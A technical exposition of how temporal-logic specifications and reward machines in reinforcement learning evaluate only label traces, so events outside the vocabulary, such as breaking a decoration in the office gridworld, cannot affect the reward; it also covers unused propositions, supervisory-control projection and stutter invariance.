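# Events outside the vocabulary of a temporal specification

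## Traces, propositions and reward machines

A temporal specification is a formal statement of how a system should behave over time. "Every request gets an answer" and "the robot fetches the coffee, takes it to the office and breaks nothing on the way" both become temporal specifications when written in a notation with an exact meaning. The usual notation is temporal logic, which Pnueli (1977) proposed as a formal basis for reasoning about what programs do as they run. Its use has since spread to hardware design, where *Formal Specification* (Tripakis, 2019) cites industrial standard languages based on it. It has also spread to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward and a programmer has to specify what the reward is for.

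A specification of this kind applies to a sequence of yes-or-no facts about the behaviour, rather than to the whole behaviour. Someone first chooses a short list of facts, such as "the agent is at the office", and a procedure that decides at each step which of them hold. An event that doesn't change the resulting sequence can't affect the result of the evaluation, however much the event matters to whoever wrote the specification.

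### The environment and the raw run

Reinforcement learning usually models an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, a transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward function $r(s, a, s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. At each step, the agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$, moves to state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, and receives the reward $r(s, a, s')$. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

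The raw run of an episode, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_n$, lists every state and action in order. It contains everything about the episode that the model can represent.

One example is the office gridworld in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), where an agent moves up, down, left or right. The agent picks up coffee at a cell marked $c$, picks up the mail at another marked cell, and delivers whatever it is carrying at the office, marked $o$. Four more cells are marked A to D, for patrol tasks. Cells marked $*$ contain decorations, which the agent breaks by stepping on them.

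Suppose the agent should receive a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office. If the state is just the agent's position, no ordinary reward function $r(s, a, s')$ can express this, because the move into the office is the same transition with or without coffee and must get the same reward. The intended reward depends on history, which makes it non-Markovian. Temporal logic and reward machines are two ways to specify such rewards, and both start by discarding most of the information in the raw run.

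### Propositions and labels

An atomic proposition is a named yes-or-no fact about the world at one step. The documentation for Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata, gives `light_on` and `door_open` as examples. A specification's vocabulary is the finite set $P$ of propositions it may use. In the office gridworld, $P$ has eight members ($c$, $o$, $*$, the mail, and A to D), and each is true when the agent stands on a cell with that mark.

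At any one step some propositions are true and the rest are false, so a subset of $P$ describes the step completely as far as the vocabulary goes. Such a subset is a label, or letter. Eight propositions allow $2^8 = 256$ labels. The office produces only nine of them, the empty set and the eight singletons, since the agent is on one cell at a time and no cell has two marks. (Usage varies here. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) applies the word "alphabet" to $P$ itself, whereas automata theory normally keeps it for the set of all subsets of $P$, written $2^P$. The letters that a specification reads are always the subsets.)

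The labelling function $L$ connects the raw run to the labels, and it comes in two forms. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines with the form $L(s)$, which assigns a label to each state. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) widened this to $L(s, a, s')$, which assigns a label to each transition, because some events, such as movement, are changes of state. "The door is open" depends only on the present state, but "the agent has just opened the door" also depends on the state before. The wider form includes the narrower one, because a transition label can ignore $s$ and $a$. Both forms are still used; *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), for example, uses the state form on a modified version of the same office.

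In practice $L$ is often a few lines of code. *ARM-FM* (2025) prints the labelling functions for a small puzzle with a key and a door. `has_key` returns true if the agent is carrying an object of type "key", and `is_door_in_env_open` scans the grid and returns true if any door is open.

Applying $L$ along a raw run gives the label trace. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) works through a short one on an office grid with coordinates. The agent starts at (4, 6), steps left onto the coffee cell at (3, 6), steps back right, then goes down twice and arrives at the office at (4, 4). The step onto the coffee cell gets the label

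$$L(\langle 4,6\rangle, \text{left}, \langle 3,6\rangle) = \{c\}$$

and the whole history becomes

$$\{\},\ \{c\},\ \{\},\ \{\},\ \{o\}.$$

The first label is empty by convention and stands for the starting position, before any action. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) omits it and uses exactly one label per transition. In both cases, the labels don't record the coordinates or the directions of the moves.

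### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for making claims about label traces. Its formulas start from the propositions in $P$ and combine them with the ordinary "not" ($\neg$) and "and" ($\wedge$), from which "or" and "implies" follow, and with four temporal operators:

$$\varphi ::= p \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \mid \mathsf{X}\varphi \mid \varphi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi_2 \mid \mathsf{F}\varphi \mid \mathsf{G}\varphi$$

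A formula is true or false at each step of a trace, and is true of the whole trace when it is true at step 0. A bare proposition $p$ is true at step $i$ if $p$ belongs to the label at step $i$. Tripakis defines the temporal operators as follows.

- Next: $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ is true at step $i$ if $\varphi$ is true at step $i+1$.
- Until: $\varphi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi_2$ is true at step $i$ if $\varphi_2$ is true at some step $k \geq i$, and $\varphi_1$ is true at every step from $i$ up to but not including $k$.
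- Eventually: $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ is true at step $i$ if $\varphi$ is true at step $i$ or some later step.
- Always: $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ is true at step $i$ if $\varphi$ is true at step $i$ and at every later step.

Two of these are conveniences. $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ abbreviates $\text{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$, and $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ abbreviates $\neg\mathsf{F}\neg\varphi$. "Next" has no such definition in terms of the others.

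Standard LTL is interpreted over infinite traces because it was developed for systems that never halt. For episodes that end, De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* keeps the same syntax, but "eventually" and "always" range only up to and including the last step. "Next" is false at the last step because no step follows. *LeanLTL* (2025) calls this "strong next" and distinguishes it from "weak next", which is true there.

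The coffee task makes a reasonable first formula:

$$\mathsf{F}(c \wedge \mathsf{F}\,o)\ \wedge\ \mathsf{G}\,\neg *$$

The formula means that at some point the agent is at the coffee, from there it eventually reaches the office, and it never stands on a decoration. The trace above, with its steps numbered from 0 to 4, satisfies it. Step 1 has $c$ in its label and the later step 4 has $o$, so the first half is true. No label contains $*$, so the second half is true as well. The trace also satisfies $\neg o\,\mathsf{U}\,c$ (no visit to the office before the coffee) and $\mathsf{X}\,c$ (coffee at step 1). The last formula would be false if the agent waited one step at the start.

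At no point did the check go back to the grid. Everything it used was in the five labels.

### Simple reward machines

An LTL formula gives a yes or a no. A reward machine gives numbers, step by step, which is what a learning agent needs. It is a finite automaton, meaning a device with a fixed, finite set of internal states that moves from one to another as it reads letters. Toro Icarte and colleagues define a simple reward machine over a vocabulary $P$ by five components:

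- a finite set $U$ of machine states,
- an initial state $u_0$ in $U$,
- a set of terminal states, separate from $U$, at which the machine stops,
- a transition function $\delta_u$, which takes a machine state and a label and returns the next machine state,
- a reward function $\delta_r$, which takes a machine state and a label and returns a number.

The machine runs alongside the environment. When the agent goes from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, the labelling function computes $\sigma = L(s, a, s')$. If the machine is in state $u$, it outputs the reward $\delta_r(u, \sigma)$ and moves to $\delta_u(u, \sigma)$. The machine state records the part of the history that matters for the task. An agent that bases its choices on both the environment state and the machine state therefore faces a Markovian problem, and standard learning algorithms apply.

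In the general definition, each machine state has a reward function over $s$, $a$ and $s'$, so the reward for a step can depend on details that are not in the label. In a simple reward machine, the reward depends only on the machine state and the label. Toro Icarte and colleagues need the general kind for a simulated running robot. The robot receives 1000 for each lap between two points and a small penalty at every step that depends on the force it applies to its joints, which is not a proposition. In both kinds, the machine state changes only according to the labels, so it cannot carry information about an earlier event that no label recorded.

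Their machine for the coffee task has two working states, $u_0$ (no coffee yet) and $u_1$ (coffee in hand). Here $t$ denotes the terminal state after a delivery and $x$ the one after a breakage. The rules are as follows.

| Machine state | Label read | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | contains $*$ | $x$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | contains $c$ but not $*$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | contains neither | $u_0$ | 0 |
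| $u_1$ | contains $*$ | $x$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | contains $o$ but not $*$ | $t$ | 1 |
| $u_1$ | contains neither | $u_1$ | 0 |

On the trace $\{\}, \{c\}, \{\}, \{\}, \{o\}$, the machine starts in $u_0$ and stays there after reading the first empty label. It moves to $u_1$ when it reads $\{c\}$ and stays there for the next two empty labels. It then reads $\{o\}$, moves to $t$ and stops. The rewards for the five steps are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1.

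An agent that visited much the same places but went to the office first would get a different result. On $\{o\}, \{c\}, \{\}$ the machine reads $\{o\}$ while still in $u_0$, where an office visit has no effect, so the total is 0 unless the agent goes back to the office. On $\{c\}, \{*\}, \{o\}$ the machine reaches $u_1$ and then $x$, where it stops before the agent gets to the office, so the coffee earns nothing.

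Camacho and colleagues show how to turn a finite-trace formula into a reward machine in two stages. Existing tools first compile the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it, though the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The second stage attaches rewards to reaching the accepting states. Not every machine can be translated back into a formula, because automata can express some patterns that finite-trace LTL cannot, such as De Giacomo and Vardi's example of a trace of even length. A formula and the machine compiled from it use the same letters, so questions about the vocabulary arise for both in the same way.

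### Two variants of the coffee task

The machine in the table gives a reward of 1 only if no decoration breaks. Two altered versions of it are useful for comparison. They were invented for illustration and do not come from Toro Icarte and colleagues.

In the first variant, the vocabulary and the labelling function stay the same, so the labels still record each time the agent steps on a decoration, but none of the machine's rules depend on $*$. A label containing $c$ moves the machine from $u_0$ to $u_1$, and a label containing $o$ then moves it to $t$ with a reward of 1. Every other label, including $\{*\}$, leaves its state unchanged.

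The second variant omits $*$ from the vocabulary, leaving seven propositions. The labelling function returns the same labels as before, but without $*$. The machine has the same rules as in the first variant, but here its designer could not have added a rule about decorations because the vocabulary has no symbol for them.

Both situations come about easily. There are published examples similar to the first. The 2018 paper of Toro Icarte and colleagues includes decorations in its vocabulary, but its reward machines for patrolling the building and for delivering coffee and mail set no condition on them. The Coffee task in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* likewise rewards getting coffee and then reaching the office, and $*$ is in the vocabulary but plays no part in the task. The second can arise because someone has to choose the vocabulary, and a natural way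 to do so is to follow the wording of the task. *RM-VLM* (2026), a method for building reward machines from English task descriptions, uses a prompt that requests a set of propositions, with the instruction to "only include propositions that are necessary for representing the tasks". This should produce a proposition for decorations if the task is "bring coffee to the office without breaking any decoration", but not if it is just "bring coffee to the office".

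In a careless run of the same length as the careful one, the agent fetches the coffee and steps on a decoration on its way to the office. With the full vocabulary, its label trace is $\{\}, \{c\}, \{*\}, \{\}, \{o\}$. The original machine stops at the third label and gives no reward, while the machine that ignores $*$ gives a reward of 1 on the same trace. Without $*$ in the vocabulary, the trace becomes $\{\}, \{c\}, \{\}, \{\}, \{o\}$, identical to that of the careful run, and the reward is again 1.

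The two variants give the same reward on every run the agent could make, and neither penalizes a broken decoration. If we judge them by reward alone, they are the same specification. What difference does it make, then, whether the vocabulary has a symbol for the damage?

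## Why runs with the same labels get the same verdict

A designer whose machine ignores broken decorations can still repair it by adding a rule, as long as $*$ is in the vocabulary. Without $*$, no formula or simple reward machine over the remaining seven propositions can separate the careful run from the careless one, because the two runs have the same label trace, and runs with the same label trace always get the same verdict.

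### Two routes, one label trace

In the earlier example, the agent starts at (4, 6), the coffee is at (3, 6) and the office is at (4, 4). Suppose that a decoration stands at (3, 5) and that no walls are in the way (both details are invented). The state is the agent's position. The careful agent goes back the way it came and then down:

$$(4,6),\ \text{left},\ (3,6),\ \text{right},\ (4,6),\ \text{down},\ (4,5),\ \text{down},\ (4,4)$$

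The careless agent goes down first, across the decoration:

$$(4,6),\ \text{left},\ (3,6),\ \text{down},\ (3,5),\ \text{right},\ (4,5),\ \text{down},\ (4,4)$$

Both routes take four moves.

| Step | Careful run | Careless run | Labels with $*$ in $P$ (careful, careless) | Label without $*$ (both runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 6) | (4, 6) | $\{\}$, $\{\}$ | $\{\}$ |
| 1 | (3, 6) | (3, 6) | $\{c\}$, $\{c\}$ | $\{c\}$ |
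| 2 | (4, 6) | (3, 5) | $\{\}$, $\{*\}$ | $\{\}$ |
| 3 | (4, 5) | (4, 5) | $\{\}$, $\{\}$ | $\{\}$ |
| 4 | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | $\{o\}$, $\{o\}$ | $\{o\}$ |

Both runs have the label trace $\{\}, \{c\}, \{\}, \{\}, \{o\}$, shown in the last column. The formulas $\mathsf{F}(c \wedge \mathsf{F}\,o)$ and $\neg o\,\mathsf{U}\,c$ are true of both, and $\mathsf{F}\,A$ (the agent eventually visits the cell marked A) is false of both. The formula $\mathsf{G}\,\neg *$ would distinguish the runs, but $*$ is not one of the seven propositions.

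### The proof for formulas

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, define an LTL specification for an MDP as a pair $(L, \varphi)$, so the labelling function $L$ is part of the specification. The evaluation of $\varphi$ uses only the trace that $L$ produces from a run, so two runs with the same trace get the same verdict.

**Theorem.** Let $\rho$ and $\rho'$ be raw runs with $L(\rho) = L(\rho')$. Then every LTL formula over $P$ has the same truth value on both.

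Put this way, the result is nearly obvious, since a formula can't be both true and false of one trace. An induction on the structure of formulas is still worth writing out, because it shows where the verdict depends on information about the run, and a small change to it proves a less obvious result about unused propositions.

Let $\ell_i$ be the label of $\rho$ at step $i$ and $\ell'_i$ the label of $\rho'$. The traces have the same length, and $\ell_i = \ell'_i$ at every step. The claim is that each formula has the same truth value at step $i$ of both traces, for every $i$. (Proving it for step 0 alone wouldn't work, because "next" and "until" depend on later steps.)

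- A proposition $p$ is true at step $i$ of the first trace exactly when $p \in \ell_i$. Since $\ell_i = \ell'_i$, the same holds for the second.
- For $\neg\varphi$ and $\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2$, the truth value depends only on the truth values of the smaller formulas at step $i$, which agree by the induction hypothesis.
- $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ is true at step $i$ when a step $i+1$ exists and $\varphi$ is true there. The traces are equally long, so that step exists in both or in neither, and $\varphi$ agrees on it by hypothesis.
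- If $\varphi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi_2$ is true at step $i$ of one trace, then some step $k \geq i$ makes $\varphi_2$ true, with $\varphi_1$ true from $i$ up to $k-1$. By hypothesis, the same $k$ works in the other trace.

"Eventually" and "always" abbreviate formulas that these cases cover, so the proof is complete. Only the case of a bare proposition uses the contents of a label, and no case uses a state or an action.

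A stronger logic doesn't help distinguish the two routes. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines a "language specification" as a set of desirable label sequences. LTL can define some of these sets, and a stronger logic can define more, such as the set of traces of even length. But each set either includes the trace $\{\}, \{c\}, \{\}, \{\}, \{o\}$ or leaves it out, so both routes get the same verdict.

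### Reward machines and policies

For a simple reward machine, the induction is over steps. The machine starts in $u_0$ on both runs. If it is in the same state $u$ on both runs before some step, it reads the same label $\sigma$, outputs the same reward $\delta_r(u, \sigma)$ and moves to the same state $\delta_u(u, \sigma)$. The two reward sequences are therefore identical, and so are their sums under any discount factor.

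Xu and colleagues write $\mathcal{A}(\ell_1 \ldots \ell_k) = r_1 \ldots r_k$ for a machine $\mathcal{A}$ that turns a label sequence into a reward sequence. They say that $\mathcal{A}$ "encodes" a reward function if it produces the correct rewards on every run of the MDP. If the intended reward differs between two runs with the same labels, no machine encodes it. Two machines that encode the same reward function may give different rewards for label sequences that the MDP never produces. For example, no cell in the office has both coffee and an office mark, so it makes no difference there whether a machine gives a reward of 100 or 0 on reading $\{c, o\}$.

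This matters for their method of inferring an unknown machine from recorded episodes, which looks for the smallest machine that fits every recorded label sequence and its rewards. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a careful delivery and 0 for a careless one, and the vocabulary lacks $*$. If the sample contains one episode of each kind, the same label sequence appears with two different final rewards, and no machine can fit both.

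So far the runs have been fixed, but a learning agent has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action, and the same policy can produce many runs. Alur and colleagues let this rule depend on the whole history of states and actions. To get the probability of a finite stretch of a run, they multiply the policy's action probabilities by the environment's transition probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of all raw runs with label trace $\lambda$ gives $\Pr_\pi(\lambda)$, the probability that policy $\pi$ produces that trace. For episodes of bounded length, if $R(\lambda)$ is the total reward that a simple machine pays on $\lambda$, discounted or not, the expected return is

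$$\sum_{\lambda} \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\lambda)\, R(\lambda).$$

The policy affects the expected return only through $\Pr_\pi(\lambda)$, so two policies with the same distribution over label traces have the same expected return. For the same reason, they satisfy any given formula with the same probability.

One policy always follows the careful route, and another chooses between the two routes with equal probability. With $*$ in the vocabulary and the original machine, their undiscounted expected returns are 1 and 0.5. Without $*$, both policies produce the same trace with probability 1, and each has an expected return of 1.

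Yang and colleagues prove a different limit. They show that no learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy from a finite number of samples in every environment, unless a fixed number of steps always decides whether the formula holds. Their limit arises because the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. Here, an agent that knew them exactly would still get equal returns from the careful policy and the coin toss.

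Designers accept the loss of information because it lets them use one specification in many environments. An ordinary reward function refers to particular states and actions, so it makes sense only in environments that have them. Alur and colleagues call a specification "abstract" if it refers only to propositions, and such a specification applies to any environment with a suitable labelling function. For example, a coffee machine that reads only $c$ and $o$ works on every floor plan because it ignores everything else about the floor.

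A missing label can also hide something useful. In *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) build reward machines from a planner's description of the task. In their Minecraft-like example, an agent can make a bridge from wood and iron, or a rope bridge from wood and grass. They prove that their machines lead to a policy with the fewest possible actions if the description is "adequate". Among other things, a shortest solution must pass through all the labels of some plan in the description. If grass has no label and the rope bridge is a way to reach the goal, they count the description as inadequate, and the guarantee does not apply.

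### Propositions that a formula doesn't use

A formula seldom uses its whole vocabulary. Finkbeiner, Geier and Passing (2021), in *Specification Decomposition for Reactive Synthesis*, write $\mathit{prop}(\varphi)$ for the propositions that occur in $\varphi$. For a trace $\sigma$ and a set $P_0$, they write $\sigma \cap P_0$ for the trace that remains after deleting every proposition outside $P_0$ from every label. This is a second projection, applied after $L$. If $\mathit{prop}(\varphi) \subseteq P_0$, then

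$$\sigma \models \varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \sigma \cap P_0 \models \varphi,$$

where $\models$ means that the formula is true of the trace.

The proof repeats the induction above, except that for $p$ in $P_0$ it uses the fact that $p$ belongs to a label $\ell$ exactly when it belongs to $\ell \cap P_0$. The other cases are unchanged because deleting propositions doesn't change the number of steps. Here the full trace and its restriction may differ. For example, the careless run has the full trace $\{\}, \{c\}, \{*\}, \{\}, \{o\}$, and its restriction to $\{c, o\}$ is $\{\}, \{c\}, \{\}, \{\}, \{o\}$. The formula $\mathsf{F}(c \wedge \mathsf{F}\,o)$ has the same truth value on both.

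Adding a proposition to the vocabulary therefore does not change the verdict of any existing formula, provided that the labelling function assigns the old propositions as before. Someone who suspects that $*$ belongs in the vocabulary can add it without rechecking the old formulas, but the addition has no effect until a formula uses it.

Adding a proposition to a reward machine takes slightly more care, because the machine must have a rule for every label. Suppose the new proposition is "it is after noon". The coffee cell then gives $\{c\}$ in the morning and a label containing both propositions in the afternoon. A rule for any label that contains $c$ covers both, but a rule for the exact label $\{c\}$ covers only the morning. The old rewards stay the same if the enlarged machine treats labels that differ only in the new proposition the same way.

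Finkbeiner and colleagues use the independence from unused propositions in reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a system from a formula. They split a large specification into parts with fewer variables and solve each part separately. If no system can satisfy a part for every choice of inputs, there is a "counterstrategy", a way of choosing inputs so that every system violates that part. They extend it to the whole specification by letting the remaining inputs take any values, and they prove that every system still violates the specification. On a benchmark for a buffer with three receivers, the synthesis tool BoSy found a solution within 28 seconds with the split but didn't finish in an hour without it.

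### Exceptions and indirect effects

The theorem for machines doesn't cover general reward machines, whose rewards can depend on more than the label. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a single-state machine of this kind can express any Markovian reward function. A designer whose vocabulary lacks $*$ could therefore subtract 1 from the reward for every move into (3, 5). Without discounting, the careful run would then have a return of 1 and the careless run a return of 0, although their label traces are identical.

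The transitions of a general machine still read only labels, so the machine goes through the same states on both runs. It can't end the episode when the decoration breaks, as the original coffee machine does. If the environment's state is just the agent's position, the machine also can't withhold the delivery reward because a decoration broke two steps earlier, since both runs make the same final move from (4, 5) to (4, 4) with the machine in the same state. If the environment's state also included a flag for "decoration broken", the reward function for that move could use the flag, but the memory would then be in the environment and not in the machine.

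Whether the theorem applies to a "reward machine" depends on how the term is defined. In Alur and colleagues' definition, transitions read environment states, so an unlabelled event can change the machine's state. They call a machine that reads only labels an "abstract reward machine". In Varricchione and colleagues' definition, transitions read only labels and the reward depends on the machine's state before and after each step, so the theorem applies.

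An event with no label of its own can still affect the verdict by changing a later label. If the broken decoration blocks (4, 5) and the office has no other entrance, the careless agent never reaches the office, so no label contains $o$ and the reward is 0. The label traces of the two runs now differ, so the theorem no longer implies equal verdicts. But the agent loses the reward only because it missed the delivery, and a locked door would produce the same labels and the same reward. If the debris falls where it doesn't block the agent, the breakage again doesn't affect the reward.

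### What the agent perceives

It would be easy to confuse all this with partial observability, where the agent lacks some information about the current state. In the two routes above, the agent lacks nothing. It knows its position at every step, and it can learn which cell holds the decoration. Its policy can depend on that knowledge, but its reward can't. (The theorem also takes the labels as computed, so it applies equally to a labelling function that gets them wrong.)

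Conversely, a specification can depend on facts the agent can't perceive. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) is named after a device in Star Wars that limits what a droid can do. In the paper, a bolt is a set of temporal formulas, each with a reward. The world has a set of states and a list of features, which are functions of the world state. Some features make up the agent's state $s$. Others, assumed for simplicity to be disjoint from these, give the truth values $\ell$ of the propositions in the formulas. A sequence of world states therefore gives a sequence of agent states and a sequence of labels, and nobody has to write down how the two are related.

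One of their examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It perceives its own position and the locations of the items and people, and it earns a reward for each delivery. The bolt requires exactly one drink and one snack for every person, and no alcohol for minors. The bolt checks this using each person's identity, age and items received, none of which the robot perceives. From the bolt, the robot gets only the extra rewards and the current states of the automata that track the formulas. In a simulation with two guests, it learned a policy that satisfied the bolt after about a minute of training. In the video game Breakout, the agent's features were the positions of the paddle and ball and the ball's direction, while the bolt used the status of each brick to require the agent to clear the columns from left to right.

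The theorem applies to the bolt's part of the reward. The robot perceives its own position, but the formulas don't mention it, so the robot earns the same bolt rewards on two evenings with the same deliveries at the same steps, whichever way it went round the tables. The robot's delivery rewards are separate and can depend on anything in its own state. De Giacomo and colleagues also describe the restriction to $P_0$ when they note that one can freely add propositions to the bolt's set, since only those that occur in the formulas have any effect.

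Features the agent can't perceive may still affect how well it can do. The main theorem of De Giacomo and colleagues is that the agent can learn an optimal policy from its own features and the automaton states, without access to $\ell$. In their proof, they note that the next automaton states depend only on the current ones and the next label $\ell'$, then drop the current label $\ell$ from the probability of what happens next. That step seems to need an extra assumption, because $\ell'$ may depend on $\ell$ in ways that neither the agent's features nor the automaton states capture. If it does, the agent faces partial observability. De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee that the agent will obey the bolt during or after training, and they say that a formal check would require a model of how the agent's actions affect the bolt's features.

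### Unobservable events in supervisory control

Supervisory control theory has a ready-made mathematics for this kind of information loss. It models a plant $G$, such as a production line, as an automaton that generates strings of events. A supervisor watches the events and disables some of them to keep the plant within a specification. Some events are observable and the rest are not. The natural projection $N$ deletes the unobservable ones, and *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) gives the usual recursive definition. With $\varepsilon$ for the empty string, $s$ for any string and $e$ for a single event,

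$$N(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon, \qquad N(se) = \begin{cases} N(s)\,e & \text{if } e \text{ is observable} \\ N(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Let the events be $c$ (fetch coffee), $b$ (break a decoration) and $o$ (reach the office), with $b$ unobservable. Then $N(cbo) = N(co) = co$.

The inverse projection $N^{-1}(w)$ is the set of all strings whose projection is $w$. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) notes that the original string is generally not unique. For example, $N^{-1}(co)$ contains $co$, $cbo$, $bcobb$ and infinitely many others. The inverse projection of a language, or set of strings, contains every string whose projection is in the language. *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* (2021) interprets this as the strings that an observer thinks could have occurred. Of these, only the strings that the plant can generate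 are real candidates.

The labelling function has an inverse in the same sense, which takes a label trace to the set of all raw runs that have it. The equal-labels theorem implies that a formula is true of every run in such a set or of none, so the runs that satisfy it form a union of these sets.

The corresponding property in supervisory control is normality. Let $\overline{K}$ contain all the strings in a specification $K$ and all their initial segments, and let $\mathcal{L}(G)$ be the set of strings that the plant can generate. In *Conditions for Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2019), $K$ is normal if

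$$\overline{K} = N^{-1}[N(\overline{K})] \cap \mathcal{L}(G).$$

Normality means that the observable events are enough to decide whether a string of the plant belongs to $\overline{K}$. Suppose the plant can generate $co$, $cbo$ and their initial segments. The specification $K = \{co\}$, which forbids breakage, isn't normal, because projecting $\overline{K}$ and then inverting the projection also gives $cb$ and $cbo$, which are not in $\overline{K}$. The specification $\{co, cbo\}$, which allows breakage, is normal. A specification written over labels is always normal in this sense, with the labelling function in place of $N$.

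Yet a supervisor can enforce $\{co\}$ without observing $b$, provided it can disable $b$. It disables $b$ from the start, so the plant can generate only $co$ and its initial segments. The reinforcement-learning counterpart would be to remove the move into (3, 5) from the agent's options. The careless run would still have the same label trace as the careful one, but it could no longer occur. The equal-labels theorem limits which runs a specification can distinguish once they have occurred, and it does not cover restrictions on the available actions.

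Natural projection also deletes events, whereas under labelling an event without a label still takes up a step, with an empty label if nothing else is true. Natural projection turns $co$ and $cbo$ into the same string, but under labelling a breakage that takes an extra step gives $\{c\}, \{\}, \{o\}$ instead of $\{c\}, \{o\}$, and the formula $\mathsf{X}\,o$ distinguishes the two. The relabelling map in *Supervisory Control of Multi-Agent Discrete-Event Systems with Partial Observation* (2021) is closer to a labelling function, since it can give several events the same name but never deletes one.

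## Stutter invariance and the hiding of steps

An event without its own label still takes up steps in the label trace, so a specification can depend on how long the event lasted, though not on what it was. How the specification treats repeated labels determines whether the duration matters.

Suppose the start, the coffee, a corridor cell and the office lie in a row, and the vocabulary has no symbol for decorations. On one run, the agent walks straight to the office. On another, it steps from the corridor onto a decoration, breaks it, steps back and walks on. The label traces are

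$$\{\},\ \{c\},\ \{\},\ \{o\} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \{\},\ \{c\},\ \{\},\ \{\},\ \{\},\ \{o\}.$$

The breakage and the step back each added an empty label, and the corridor already had one. In general, a step that changes none of the propositions repeats the current label.

The condition that no proposition changes is easy to overlook. In the earlier comparison with natural projection, a breakage between the coffee and the office turned $\{c\}, \{o\}$ into $\{c\}, \{\}, \{o\}$. The new label differs from the one before it because $c$ became false when the agent left the coffee. The formula $\mathsf{F}(c \wedge (c\,\mathsf{U}\,o))$, which requires the agent to go directly from the coffee to the office, is true of the first trace and false of the second.

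### Stutter equivalence

Two label traces are stutter-equivalent if replacing each run of equal consecutive labels with a single label makes them identical. Both corridor traces reduce to $\{\}, \{c\}, \{\}, \{o\}$. The traces $\{c\}, \{o\}$ and $\{c\}, \{\}, \{o\}$ have no consecutive repeats and they differ, so they are not stutter-equivalent.

The finite trace $\{c\}, \{o\}$ and the infinite trace $\{c\}, \{o\}, \{o\}, \ldots$ both shrink to $\{c\}, \{o\}$, although only the first ends. Krook, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Stutter Bisimulation for Abstraction and Controller Synthesis with Disturbance*, keep them apart by requiring that the two traces be both finite or both infinite. Furia and Spoletini, in *On Relaxing Metric Information in Linear Temporal Logic*, consider only infinite traces and change the rule for removing labels. They call a step redundant if the next label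 is the same and a different label occurs later. An endless repetition of one label therefore contains no redundant steps and is kept in full.

A specification is stutter-invariant if it gives the same verdict on any two stutter-equivalent traces.

### Why the number of copies needs "next"

The formula $\mathsf{F}(c \wedge \mathsf{F}\,o)$ is true of both corridor traces. The formula $\mathsf{XXX}\,o$ (the agent is at the office three steps after the start) is true of the first and false of the second, where the agent arrives at step 5.

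The "next" operator can reveal that extra steps occurred but not what happened in them, so $\mathsf{XXX}\,o$ does not detect the broken decoration. On a third run, the agent stands in the corridor for two extra steps. This run has the same label trace as the one with the breakage, so by the equal-labels theorem every formula has the same truth value on both.

A formula without "next" can't be used to detect even the extra steps. To see why, let $t'$ be a trace $t$ with one extra copy of the label at step $k$. Each step $i$ of $t'$ corresponds to step $m(i)$ of $t$, where $m(i) = i$ for $i \leq k$ and $m(i) = i - 1$ for $i > k$, so both copies correspond to step $k$. The claim is that a formula without "next" has the same truth value at step $i$ of $t'$ as at step $m(i)$ of $t$.

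- For a proposition, this holds because a step and its counterpart have the same label. "Not" and "and" depend only on smaller formulas at the same step.
- Suppose $\varphi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi_2$ is true at step $i$ of $t'$ because $\varphi_2$ is true at a later step $j$ (or at $i$ itself). Then $\varphi_2$ is true at $m(j)$ in $t$. Every step of $t$ from $m(i)$ up to but not including $m(j)$ is the counterpart of some step from $i$ up to $j - 1$, so $\varphi_1$ is true there.
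- Conversely, suppose it is true at $m(i)$ in $t$ because $\varphi_2$ is true at step $q$. Take the earliest step of $t'$, from $i$ onwards, whose counterpart is $q$. All the steps from $i$ to just before it have counterparts before $q$, where $\varphi_1$ is true.

The proof fails for "next" because the step after the first copy in $t'$ is the second copy, whose counterpart is $k$, while the step after $k$ in $t$ is $k + 1$. The same proof covers any finite number of copies at each place, because it depends only on the order of the counterparts.

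### The converse, and how hard invariance is to check

Lamport observed that formulas without "next" are stutter-invariant. Peled and Wilke proved the converse in 1997. As Furia and Spoletini state it, if an LTL formula defines a set of traces closed under stutter equivalence, then some formula without "next" defines the same set.

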